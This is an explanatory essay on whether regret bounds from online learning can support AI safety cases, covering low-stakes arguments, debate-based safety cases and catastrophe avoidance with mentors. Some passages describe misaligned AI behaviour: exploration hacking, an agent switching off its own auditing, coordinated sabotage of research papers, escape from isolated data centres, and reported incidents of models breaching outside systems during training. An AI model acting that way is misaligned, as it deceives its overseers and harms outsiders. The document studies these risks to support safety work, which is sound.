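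Christiano gave a fuller argument in 2021. Gradient descent may miss the best parameters, but the relevant regret is measured against the best model that training can find. Imperfect training limits safe and unsafe models alike. Any satisfactory method of building safe systems must already show that a safe model is not much harder to find than an unsafe one of similar ability, and Christiano argued that a regret bound against the safe model needs almost nothing more. He called the argument heuristic and said he would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

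The weak point is the phrase "the best model that training can find". If it means whatever model gradient descent ends up with, regret is low by definition, and low regret guarantees nothing about safety. If it means a model that a different training run would have found, low regret is an empirical claim, which could be false when the learner's earlier training makes that model harder to reach.

Experiments on *loss of plasticity* show that this can happen. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on a long series of tasks gradually lost their ability to learn. In one experiment, each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy was as high as 89 per cent on early tasks but fell to about 77 per cent by the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so a fresh network would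 have done better.

This result contradicts the expectation that a developer can simply keep training. If the old learner's error rate stays 12 percentage points above a fresh learner's, it makes 12 million extra errors in 10⁸ decisions, and the total grows in proportion to T rather than √T. The result is still consistent with a regret bound against a fixed model, because there may be no fixed model that does well on all 2,000 tasks.

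Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss by resetting a small fraction of little-used units during training. Penalties on large parameters also helped. A company could also start again from an earlier copy of its model. These remedies support a weaker version of Christiano's claim, in which some practical training method, not necessarily plain gradient descent, keeps regret low.

The evidence on language models is thinner and mostly concerns one or two stages of training instead of thousands of changes. Jacob Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model with a billion parameters scored over 2 per cent worse after instruction training if it had first been trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They attributed this to its parameters becoming more sensitive to change. The drop after one round is small, but nobody knows how such losses would add up over years of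 online training. UK AISI also asks whether theory can bound how fast a model forgets its safety constraints when developers keep fine-tuning it.

The theorem fits short fine-tuning runs best. If the parameters move so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of them, the standard training loss is almost convex. The proof then nearly applies when the learner is compared with models in the same small region, but the developer still has to show that this region contains a good model. For longer runs, the best available evidence comes from directly testing whether the learner, after many artificial changes, still recovers as quickly as a fresh copy.

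### A constant bound with an unknown constant

A proven regret bound can also be much worse than observed performance because the theorem and the experiment measure different things. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) examines methods that repeatedly ask people which of a chatbot's replies they prefer, estimate a reward for each reply from those choices, and shift the chatbot towards replies with high estimated rewards. Earlier theorems limited the regret of these methods to a multiple of log T, but the methods seemed to do better in practice.

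The earlier theorems measure regret over the whole distribution of replies, including a penalty for moving away from the original model. Kang counts only whether the reply with the highest estimated reward is the best one. He calls this measure temperature-zero regret, and its total stays below a fixed limit however long the run continues. In a simulation with six possible replies, it stopped growing after about 100 rounds.

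The fixed limit can be enormous. Its main term is the logarithm of a covering number divided by

$$c=\frac{\gamma_0^2\,e^{-4\eta BK}}{128\,(\ln K+2B)^2},$$

where K is the number of replies that a person compares at once, B is the largest reward, η controls how strongly the chatbot favours high rewards, and γ₀ measures how clearly people's choices reveal a wrong estimate. Suppose K is 2, η is 1 and γ₀ is 0.01. If B is 1, 1/c is about 3 × 10¹⁰. If B is 5, it is about 3 × 10²⁵. The proof shows that γ₀ is positive but gives no way to calculate it, so a developer knows that a limit exists without knowing what it is.

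The theorem also assumes that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, that one of the candidate reward functions is exactly right, and that the best reply to each prompt beats every other by a minimum margin. An attacker's prompts violate the first assumption.

Kang attributes the logarithmic growth in the earlier results to the randomness of the chatbot's replies, but this explanation seems incomplete. The ideal chatbot in the older measure also replies at random, and the regret would be zero if the estimated rewards were exactly right. The growth must therefore come from small remaining errors in the rewards, which change how often the chatbot gives each reply. A developer can ignore those errors if the chatbot always gives its top-ranked reply, but if it picks replies at random, they may determine how often it gives a harmful one. The older measure is therefore more relevant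 to safety.

### When no comparison model fits

Kang assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. This assumption is common in learning theory, where it is called *realizability*, and the halving algorithm also requires it. Bounds that hold without it, such as the one for weighted voting, are called *agnostic*. They compare the learner with the best candidate, which may still be poor.

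Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has explained why this matters for an AI system that learns what its user believes and wants. If one of the system's models fits the user accurately, a regret bound can show that the system will come to act as the user would wish. If the user is too complicated for any of the models to fit, the bound guarantees nothing. The system may still learn enough to exploit some of the user's habits. It could then be capable of catastrophic damage without being capable enough to understand that the user would object. A more capable system might be safer in this respect, because its models could include one that fits.

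A larger comparison class is more likely to contain a member that fits well, but it also requires a longer run. The developer can compute how much longer, but not how well the best member will do on commands that haven't arrived.

Kosoy therefore proposed a second requirement that doesn't depend on a good fit. The system must do no worse than a fairly safe baseline, such as sending every command to a person. In the comparison, the best possible policy takes over from either one when a chosen event S happens. The system's "dangerousness" is the expected value of following the baseline until S minus that of following the system until S. The takeover matters because a system might do no harm today but destroy opportunities that a better system could have used.

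Kosoy thought such a guarantee might be possible because a system can test its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions. It can then rely on the predictions if they are accurate and fall back on the baseline otherwise. But she also pointed out that although the system can learn how a user would answer a question, in the worst case it would have to search all possible counterarguments to be certain that none would change the answer.

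UK AISI wants researchers to prove a regret bound that handles misspecification and irreversible errors together. Average regret would have to approach zero even if the true environment lies outside the set of models and contains traps, which are states the learner can't recover from. The proposed test case is a password-guessing game, where wrong guesses may reveal nothing about the right one. UK AISI knows of no earlier work on this question.

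The same agenda includes the goal of guarantees that apply to agents on real hardware, rather than to idealised learners with unlimited computing power. Researchers would need a set of models rich enough to describe the world but simple enough for a computer to calculate the regret in a reasonable time. A further question in the agenda is whether a variant of the Littlestone dimension, for learners that may give several possible answers, can extend to deep networks and predict their resistance to attacks better than the classical version does. If so, developers could measure the comparison class by how a network behaves instead of by how many parameters it has.

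## What the bound supports when single errors can be absorbed

Suppose a learner has low regret, even if the evidence comes from experiments rather than a theorem. Christiano argued in 2021 that this is enough in a low-stakes setting. A company that can absorb a few bad decisions cares only about average performance, so it can train the model on the decisions that come up in use without first finding every failure input.

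### The low-stakes argument

Christiano compares the model with an *aligned* one, which is about as capable but acts as its overseers intend. U<sub>t</sub>(y) is the expected total utility if the model outputs y in decision t and the aligned model makes every later decision. Utility can be any measure of value, such as dollars.

One premise is that a single decision can do only limited harm. For any two outputs y and y′, U<sub>t</sub>(y) and U<sub>t</sub>(y′) differ by at most ρ. This difference includes later consequences, so if an agent deletes a file, the loss covers everything that follows from the missing file, assuming an aligned model handles the aftermath.

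The developer must also be able to correct the model quickly. A latency of k means that the developer has trained the model on everything up to decision t before the model makes decision t + k. This requires that the model can't corrupt its own training. Suppose an agent switches off the auditing of its work. The loss measured by U may be small, because an aligned agent would switch the auditing back on at the next step. But the real agent may leave it off, and then no feedback arrives and k has no limit.

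The argument also assumes that the training signal measures U correctly. Christiano accepts that nobody can measure U exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. He asks only that the model do as well as the aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time.

Finally, the learner needs a regret bound against the aligned model. For neural networks this is a hope, which some experiments support and others contradict. The aligned model also changes over time, because it has to match the learner's growing abilities. Christiano expects bounds against modified versions of the learner to cover this. He would also accept a bound against one fixed model, the most competent aligned model at the end of training.

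The proof swaps the aligned model for the learner one decision at a time. Let y<sub>t</sub> be the learner's output and y*<sub>t</sub> the aligned model's. On average, U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>) equals U<sub>t+1</sub>(y*<sub>t+1</sub>), because both describe the same course of events: the learner makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes the rest. The intermediate terms therefore cancel in the sum

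$$U_1(y^*_1)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

On the left is the utility if the aligned model makes all T decisions, minus the utility if the learner makes them all. On the right are T separate losses, each at most ρ, which add up to the learner's regret against the aligned model. If the losses are convex and k is 1, gradient descent keeps this sum to a multiple of ρ√T. For any latency, Christiano's goal is a total utility within

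$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$$

of the aligned model's, where O(·) stands for "at most some constant times".

This argument doesn't require future decisions to resemble past ones. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new inputs corrects it, and each bad decision in the meantime causes a loss of at most ρ. The premise about ρ also concerns the setting rather than the model, so a company can examine it without understanding how the model works, for example by checking its backups and capping the payments an agent may make.

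### What the bound allows in dollars

The formula still assumes a training signal that recognises every error. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for the errors it misses:

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T),$$

where ε′ is an upper limit on the fraction of decisions that a well-trained model still gets wrong.

Suppose an agent's decisions are worth $10 each on average, the worst possible decision costs $1,000, the latency is 1,000 decisions, and ε′ is one in 10,000. With the hidden constant set to 1, the two terms come to the following amounts. The percentages are shares of the total value of the agent's work.

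| Decisions (T) | Total value | Loss while learning, ρk√T | Loss from missed errors, ρε′T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | $1 billion | $10 billion (1,000%) | $10 million (1%) |
| 10¹⁰ | $100 billion | $100 billion (100%) | $1 billion (1%) |
| 10¹² | $10 trillion | $1 trillion (10%) | $100 billion (1%) |
| 10¹⁴ | $1,000 trillion | $10 trillion (1%) | $10 trillion (1%) |

At 1,000 decisions a second, the agent makes 10⁸ decisions in 28 hours. At that point, the bound allows a loss ten times the value of all the agent's work. The allowed loss falls below the value of the work only after 10¹⁰ decisions, or about four months, and takes 32 years to fall to 10 per cent of that value.

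These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because Christiano's formula grows in proportion to k. He works out only the case k = 1 and expects longer latencies to behave similarly. Running k learners in rotation, as described earlier for the halving algorithm, gives ρ√(kT) instead. The loss while learning is then at most 32 per cent of the total value at 10⁸ decisions and 0.3 per cent at 10¹². These percentages leave out a constant factor that raises the loss. For weighted voting over a million candidates the factor is 2.6, so reaching any given percentage takes about seven times as many decisions.

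The share lost to missed errors stays at 1 per cent for as long as the agent runs, and only a better training signal can lower it. If the signal missed one error in every 100 decisions, the loss from missed errors alone could equal the entire value of the work.

Christiano gives the same warning without numbers. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, that world can still go wrong through a thousand small decisions that nobody recognises as errors. He therefore thinks the main difficulty in low-stakes settings is finding a good training signal.

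### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom worked at UK AISI, sketch how a developer might obtain such a signal and build a safety case on it. The AI system in their sketch does research inside an AI company and is somewhat better at it than people. Human reviewers can't reliably judge its answers, so the developer trains it by *debate*. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or simulated judge decides which is right, and training rewards them accordingly.

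The company runs two copies of the system. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. The other runs in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a research question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. Throughout, further debates check every answer and action, and the developer retrains the system on the results every k steps.

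The safety case for the research copy has four claims. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. An agent that plays this well errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Online training keeps its error rate in deployment below a higher limit, ε. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

To support the claim about training, the developer has to show that the debaters are close to an equilibrium. As in self-play between an attacker and a defender, a plateau in scores isn't enough to show this. The plateau may be due to *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning it.

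The developer therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that no untried strategy would have earned much more reward. Nobody knows how to get one. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, training one debater further while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. A method for finding contexts in which the model would behave differently could also help. The guarantee resembles a counterexample oracle's report that no counterexamples remain, but it is less demanding because small missed gains don't matter. With such a guarantee, the developer also doesn't have to define or detect scheming, provided the reward is sound.

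Even an honest learner might take too long to reach the equilibrium. The best evidence that training can reach it comes from games small enough to write out as a table, and debate is too large for that. Buhl and colleagues warn that debate may have "bad constants or exponents". For example, a model may know something from long experience, and turning that knowledge into a step-by-step argument could take an enormous number of steps. If training time grows as the sixth power of a problem's size instead of the square, a problem of size 1,000 takes 10¹⁸ steps instead of a million.

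The claim about ε′ depends on a hypothetical computation that is too large to run. It expands every argument and counterargument to the end and asks a judge about each one. If each argument has ten parts and the tree of arguments is ten levels deep, the computation needs ten billion judgements. A debate follows one path through the tree, as a game of Go follows one line of play, and good debaters choose the path that matters. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full computation, and that those answers are nearly always true.

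Both steps have gaps. A debater can make an *obfuscated argument*, which has a flaw that neither side can find in a practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one side breaks its case into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published it later in 2025 and proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, as long as slight changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Nobody knows whether real research questions have this stability. If they don't, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but useless. The protocol also lets a debater use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who hears only one subclaim won't notice.

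Human error may be harder to deal with. Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but shared biases don't, and training rewards arguments that exploit them. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring these biases in mathematics, where people can check the right answer, though the result may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Experiments so far show that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. They haven't reliably shown this when the judge has the same information as the debaters, which is closer to the situation in the safety case. The sketch gives no values for ε and ε′, so the 1 per cent in the table above is only an illustration.

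The claim about deployment relies on the regret bound. UK AISI explains in a summary of the sketch that a sound training signal and an exploration guarantee give an error bound, which can be used to prove regret bounds for online training. But the sketch needs the error rate to stay below ε, and a regret bound limits only the total over a long run, so errors could be very frequent on one day even if the total is small. This matters most for the claim about harm.

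### From error rate to harm

Buhl and colleagues consider three ways the isolated agent could do serious harm: false research papers, malicious code in its output, and escape from the data centre. They work out the argument only for false papers. They suppose that the agent needs at least Z bad actions to produce a false paper that survives the company's checks, and argue that an agent with an error rate of at most ε can't take that many in one run.

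Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and Z is 30. The agent takes 10 bad actions in an average run. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more bad actions in a run is about one in four million.

This figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If the true error rate is 0.002, the chance rises to about 2 per cent. If the agent becomes more capable during deployment and needs only 15 bad actions, the chance is about 8 per cent. Buhl and colleagues mention that this could happen, because online training may improve the agent's abilities along with its honesty.

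Whether the errors are independent matters even more. An agent that misunderstands one instruction may make ten related errors in a row, and an agent that is trying to sabotage the paper will make every error serve that goal. In the table, the average stays at 10 bad actions per run, but the actions occur in groups that are independent of one another.

| Bad actions in each group | Chance of 30 or more in a run |
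|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.000025% |
| 2 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 30 | 28% |
| Any pattern, worst case | 33% |

If an agent averages 10 bad actions per run, Markov's inequality implies that at most a third of its runs can contain 30 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 10. An agent can reach this limit by taking exactly 30 bad actions in a third of its runs and none in the others. A regret bound allows the same pattern over time. In 10,000 runs, or 10⁸ actions, an error rate of 0.001 permits 100,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 3,333 papers at 30 per paper.

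To bring the worst case down to one in a million by lowering the error rate alone, the developer would need an ε of 3 × 10⁻⁹, or one bad action in about 330 million. Evidence that each action has at most a 0.001 chance of being bad, whatever the agent did before, would be more useful, because the figure of one in four million would then hold even without independence. An agent that has begun to sabotage a paper violates this condition, since its next action is much more likely to be bad. Debate training limits the average error rate, but the rate could still be high after a first error.

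Online training can interrupt sabotage only if corrections reach the agent quickly enough. With a latency of 1,000, the agent can take all 30 bad actions before any correction reaches it. If the judges don't recognise the actions as bad, the agent receives no correction.

Buhl and colleagues assume that the errors the training signal misses may form a coordinated plan, and they count every error as if it had the worst possible effect. They then call the step from error rate to harm straightforward, based on the expected number of bad actions. That is true if the expected number is far below the threshold Z, but an expected 10 bad actions against a threshold of 30 gives little protection.

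Their deployment plan includes two further safeguards. Resetting the data centre should stop errors from accumulating across runs, although copies of the same model might act alike without communicating. A checker also debates each finished paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that five debates would all miss it would be 1 in 100,000. Repetition helps least with flaws that exploit a bias shared by all the judges, because such a flaw could pass five debates as easily as one. These are also the errors that debate training is least likely to remove.

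The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a later paper on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power and holds that a safety case should cover a system from its development until after its release. By that standard, a developer also has to account for harm done while the system is learning to debate.

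### Errors during training and testing

The plan to use up the regret before release treats errors in training as harmless, and events in 2026 showed that they may not be. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models under test got past their restrictions and breached outside systems. Singh reported for Reuters in October, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, a misconfigured network setting gave one of OpenAI's models limited internet access during training. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

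These incidents show that errors made while learning can do harm. This doesn't refute the low-stakes argument, which requires only that someone can absorb the harm and correct the model. The two companies detected the behaviour, and OpenAI paused training and tightened its controls, much as someone following the argument would. But the people harmed included outsiders who had never agreed to absorb the harm, so a company that estimates ρ from its own losses will get too low a figure.

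Deliberately provoking errors increases the exposure. In the earlier example, a red team had to force at least 21,300 extra mistakes from the command screen to use up its regret. If one mistake in 10,000 affected a system outside the test environment, the exercise would cause about two such incidents. The developer depends more on containment as the mistakes the red team provokes become more dangerous.

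The incidents also bear on the latency. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 1,000 decisions a second, agents make 3.6 million decisions in that hour. If each could cost $1,000, the worst case is $3.6 billion. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That cuts the number of decisions after the order to 35,000, but somebody still has to notice the problem before giving the order.

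The debate sketch depends on an isolated data centre, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) explains that the company tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is an adversarial search for containment failures, and like other searches it can miss some. Singh reported that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A developer who hoped to avoid a complete search of the model by keeping the stakes low therefore still needs a thorough search of the containment to show that the stakes are low.

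OpenAI's rules have for some time addressed harm that a model could cause before release. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, which it began rewriting in August 2026, requires safeguards while developing any model with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework also focuses on harms that the low-stakes argument can't cover. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" among the criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks.

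### What developers' safety cases rest on

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety cases to begin before deployment. Developers would have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding actions that succeed.) Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

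The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should stop rewarding models for cheating on tasks, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, attack their own test environments, and keep records that agents can't alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior leaders should review each safety case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and none of these measures involves a regret bound.

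No safety case published by a developer appears to rest on such a bound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers of current systems could use tests to show that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that more capable models would need an argument based on safeguards or the model's own dispositions. Anthropic has published sketches for a hypothetical model that may be able to cause a catastrophe and undermine its monitoring. Their arguments are based on the model's internal workings, monitoring, and what its training rewarded. The last is the closest to the debate sketch, but it doesn't include a calculation of how many errors remain.

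OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases. It also said that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on security and isolation. Outside assessors are now examining some of its evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo Research will assess: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four concern whether a bad pattern exists, and none limits the number of errors over a long run.

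OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggest that the criteria for the first level focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

Developers have good reasons to prefer evidence of this kind. They can test a monitor or a network barrier directly, but they don't know the constant in a large model's regret bound and haven't measured ε′. Yet monitoring is also where a safety case could most easily use a regret bound. Suppose a company uses weighted voting to choose among 100 monitors, and an auditor checks every verdict. Over a million decisions, the expected number of errors exceeds the best monitor's by at most about 1,500, or 0.15 per cent of decisions. This bound requires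 no assumptions about the neural networks inside the monitors, because the theorem treats each monitor as a fixed candidate. It doesn't show that the best monitor is good enough, and it is useful only where a missed alarm does limited damage.

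## What the bound supports when one error is irreversible

A limit on the total number of errors gives little protection when a single missed alarm can do unlimited damage. The company with the command screen wants to know the probability that no command will ever erase the only copy of its records. That probability is the product of the chances of avoiding the erasure at each decision, whereas regret is a sum over decisions.

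### Risk that multiplies

Write r<sub>t</sub> for the probability that decision t causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability that T decisions pass without one is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t)\le e^{-(r_1+\dots+r_T)}.$$

The decisions don't have to be independent, because each r<sub>t</sub> already takes the earlier ones into account. Even a risk of 10⁻⁶ per decision leaves only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10⁶ decisions, and a 0.005 per cent chance over 10⁷.

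An ordinary regret bound permits much worse. If the total risk equals √T, it reaches 1,000 after 10⁶ decisions, and the chance of getting that far without a catastrophe is below 10⁻⁴³⁰. In the command screen with a million candidates, suppose that one wrong answer in a thousand destroys the records. Over 10⁶ commands, the bound allows about 2,600 excess errors, which means an expected 2.6 disasters and roughly a 7 per cent chance of none. Over 10⁹ commands, it allows 83,000 excess errors, and the chance of no disaster falls to about 10⁻³⁶, even though the error rate is 30 times lower.

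Even if one candidate is perfect, the halving algorithm is only guaranteed to make at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs, and any of those could be fatal.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore sets the stricter goal of making the total excess risk, not just the average, approach zero as T grows. T is the planned length of the run, and the developer chooses the learner's settings to suit it. A learner set up for a billion decisions has to be more cautious from the start than one set up for a thousand. This is how the total can shrink as T grows, even though further decisions can't undo a risk already taken.

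No learner can reach this goal by trial and error alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. The learner needs another source of information about danger, such as a simulation or a supervisor.

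### Staging catastrophes in training

In 2016 Christiano proposed staging the catastrophes in training, where they do no harm. A judge looks at transcripts, which are records of what an agent observed and did in one episode, and decides which are catastrophic. The developer can also show the judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has met the real world. In use there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure. The aim is to earn as much reward as the best policy in the comparison class that never makes a catastrophic decision. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation.)

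The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that if the judge went by outcomes alone, no policy would be safe, because an environment that can do anything can produce a disaster whatever the agent does.

With unlimited computing power, the developer could build a counterexample oracle by running the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. The agent would train on each catastrophe found, with a reward of −1, until none remained. But if the environment can respond in 100 ways at each of 20 steps, every search would have to cover 10⁴⁰ sequences of responses.

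Christiano's practical substitute is a second model that plays the environment and is rewarded for steering the agent into a catastrophe. The real episode begins once this adversary has failed N times in a row. He doubted that the method could work on its own, and a rough calculation supports his doubt. To keep the total risk over 10⁶ episodes below 1 per cent, the risk per episode must be below about 10⁻⁸. If the adversary's games were no more likely than real episodes to end in catastrophe, the 3/n rule would require about 300 million games without one. The adversary therefore has to be much better than chance at finding catastrophes, and the developer has to know how much better.

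*Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's from the same period, expresses this requirement as a formula. The developer tries several candidate policies in a training phase and then deploys one. Each candidate's payoff is its average reward, between 0 and 1, minus c/τ, where c is its risk of catastrophe per decision and τ is the developer's risk tolerance. If τ is 10⁻⁹, a risk of one in a billion cancels the largest possible reward.

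Tests on ordinary inputs would take far too long. The payoff of a single test can be anywhere from 1 down to about −10⁹, and the number of tests in the standard method grows with the square of that range. The developer instead guesses which inputs are dangerous. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in deployment, and let q(x) be its probability among the inputs on which a given candidate causes a catastrophe. The developer's guess at q, written q̂, must contain a *grain of truth*, which means that for some known constant a and every input x,

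$$\hat q(x)\ge\frac{q(x)}{a}.$$

The developer draws test inputs from q̂ and corrects for this choice by importance sampling, with weights p(x)/q̂(x). If C(x) is the candidate's probability of causing a catastrophe on x, then q(x) equals p(x)C(x)/c, and the weighted risk in any one test is

$$\frac{p(x)}{\hat q(x)}\,C(x)\le a\,c.$$

A candidate whose risk c is within the tolerance τ therefore receives a penalty of at most a in one test, instead of 1/τ. The developer can cap every penalty at a without changing the scores of acceptable candidates. A candidate with c above τ still loses at least 1 on average, which cancels the largest possible reward.

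The number of tests now grows with a² instead of 1/τ². If a is 1,000 and τ is 10⁻⁹, this reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 10¹². In the discussion that followed, a supporter of the idea said that even a² was almost certainly more than necessary.

If one candidate has no risk, the chosen candidate's risk is very probably not much above τ. The total risk over 10⁶ decisions is then about 0.1 per cent, and the developer can choose a smaller τ for a longer deployment. High-stakes settings require this kind of guarantee, but it depends on knowing a and p.

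The grain of truth has to hold for every candidate and every input. If a catastrophe happens only when the input contains a digital signature that nobody can forge, no practical guess will give such inputs more than a negligible probability, so a is astronomically large. The developer has no general way to check whether the grain of truth holds. Computing the weights also requires knowing the exact distribution of deployment inputs, which an attacker can change. The training phase has to be harmless too, and *Online Learning 2* warns that a system able to escape its simulation would invalidate the procedure.

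### Asking a mentor

A supervisor can provide information about danger without a catastrophe having to happen. In a 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a *mentor*, who shows it what to do on the current input. The agent never observes how risky an action was, since people normally see only whether a catastrophe happened. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of completing all T decisions without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own probability of doing so. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so the share of decisions where it asks for help has to approach zero.

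To act alone, the agent has to apply the mentor's advice to inputs the mentor hasn't seen. The model assumes *local generalisation*. Suppose the mentor chose some action on input x′. If the agent takes the same action on input x, its risk exceeds that of the mentor's own choice on x by at most

$$L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs and L is a constant.

This assumption isn't enough. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10⁷ equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has no extra risk at the edges of the section and an extra risk of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the middle, the most that local generalisation allows when L is 1. The safe action varies between sections without a pattern, so the mentor's advice in one section doesn't help in the others.

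If the agent makes 10⁹ decisions and asks the mentor a million times, at least nine-tenths of the sections never get a question, and there the agent can only guess. It guesses wrong about 450 million times, at an average risk of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, so the risks add up to about 11. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that for every agent whose share of decisions spent asking shrinks to zero as the number of decisions T grows, there is an environment like this in which its regret approaches 1.

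The positive theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows. This class must have finite Littlestone dimension, but finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is enough if the inputs are random and not too concentrated in any small region.

1. Before the run, it replaces the class by a finite list of representative policies, all with the same weight.
2. On each input, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees.
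3. Otherwise it draws a policy at random in proportion to weight and notes the action that the policy proposes.
4. It looks for the nearest recorded input on which the mentor chose that same action. If none lies within a set distance δ, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.
5. If there is one within δ, it takes the proposed action.

Steps 2 and 3 are weighted voting with occasional feedback, and the ordinary theory of regret limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor. Step 4 limits what each disagreement can cost. Since the mentor has approved the same action on an input within δ, local generalisation caps the extra risk at Lδ. If R is the limit on the expected number of disagreements, the total excess risk is at most

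$$L\,\delta\,R.$$

An ordinary regret bound can therefore support a high-stakes argument if another mechanism makes each error nearly harmless. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that any learner with a suitable bound can fill the role of steps 2 and 3. For example, if R is 83,000 and L is 1, a δ of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ keeps the total below 1 per cent.

A small δ requires asking the mentor more questions. If one number between 0 and 1 describes each input, the mentor may have to cover about 8 million small intervals. With two numbers, there may be 7 × 10¹³ small squares to cover, far more than the number of decisions in any realistic run.

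The 2024 theorem balances risk against the number of questions. With n numbers per input, the expected number of disagreements grows roughly as T<sup>1/(2n+1)</sup>, while δ shrinks as T<sup>−2/(2n+1)</sup>. Longer runs contain more mistakes, but the risk from each one falls faster than their number rises, so the total risk shrinks as T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup>. The next table applies these rates to 10⁹ decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms that would make most of the figures worse.

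| Numbers describing each input (n) | Excess risk over the whole run | Share of decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10 | 37% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 95% |

If each input consisted of ten numbers, the excess risk would fall to 1 per cent only in a run of 10⁴² decisions. Language models typically represent each token with thousands of numbers.

### What the mentor and the distances must be like

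The guarantee is relative to the mentor, and a mentor with a 10⁻⁶ risk of catastrophe per decision has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one in a million decisions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can do a task almost perfectly safely, it may be better not to automate it. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. A human auditor can't do that for a screen that judges 1,000 commands a second, even if only 3 per cent of them need an answer.

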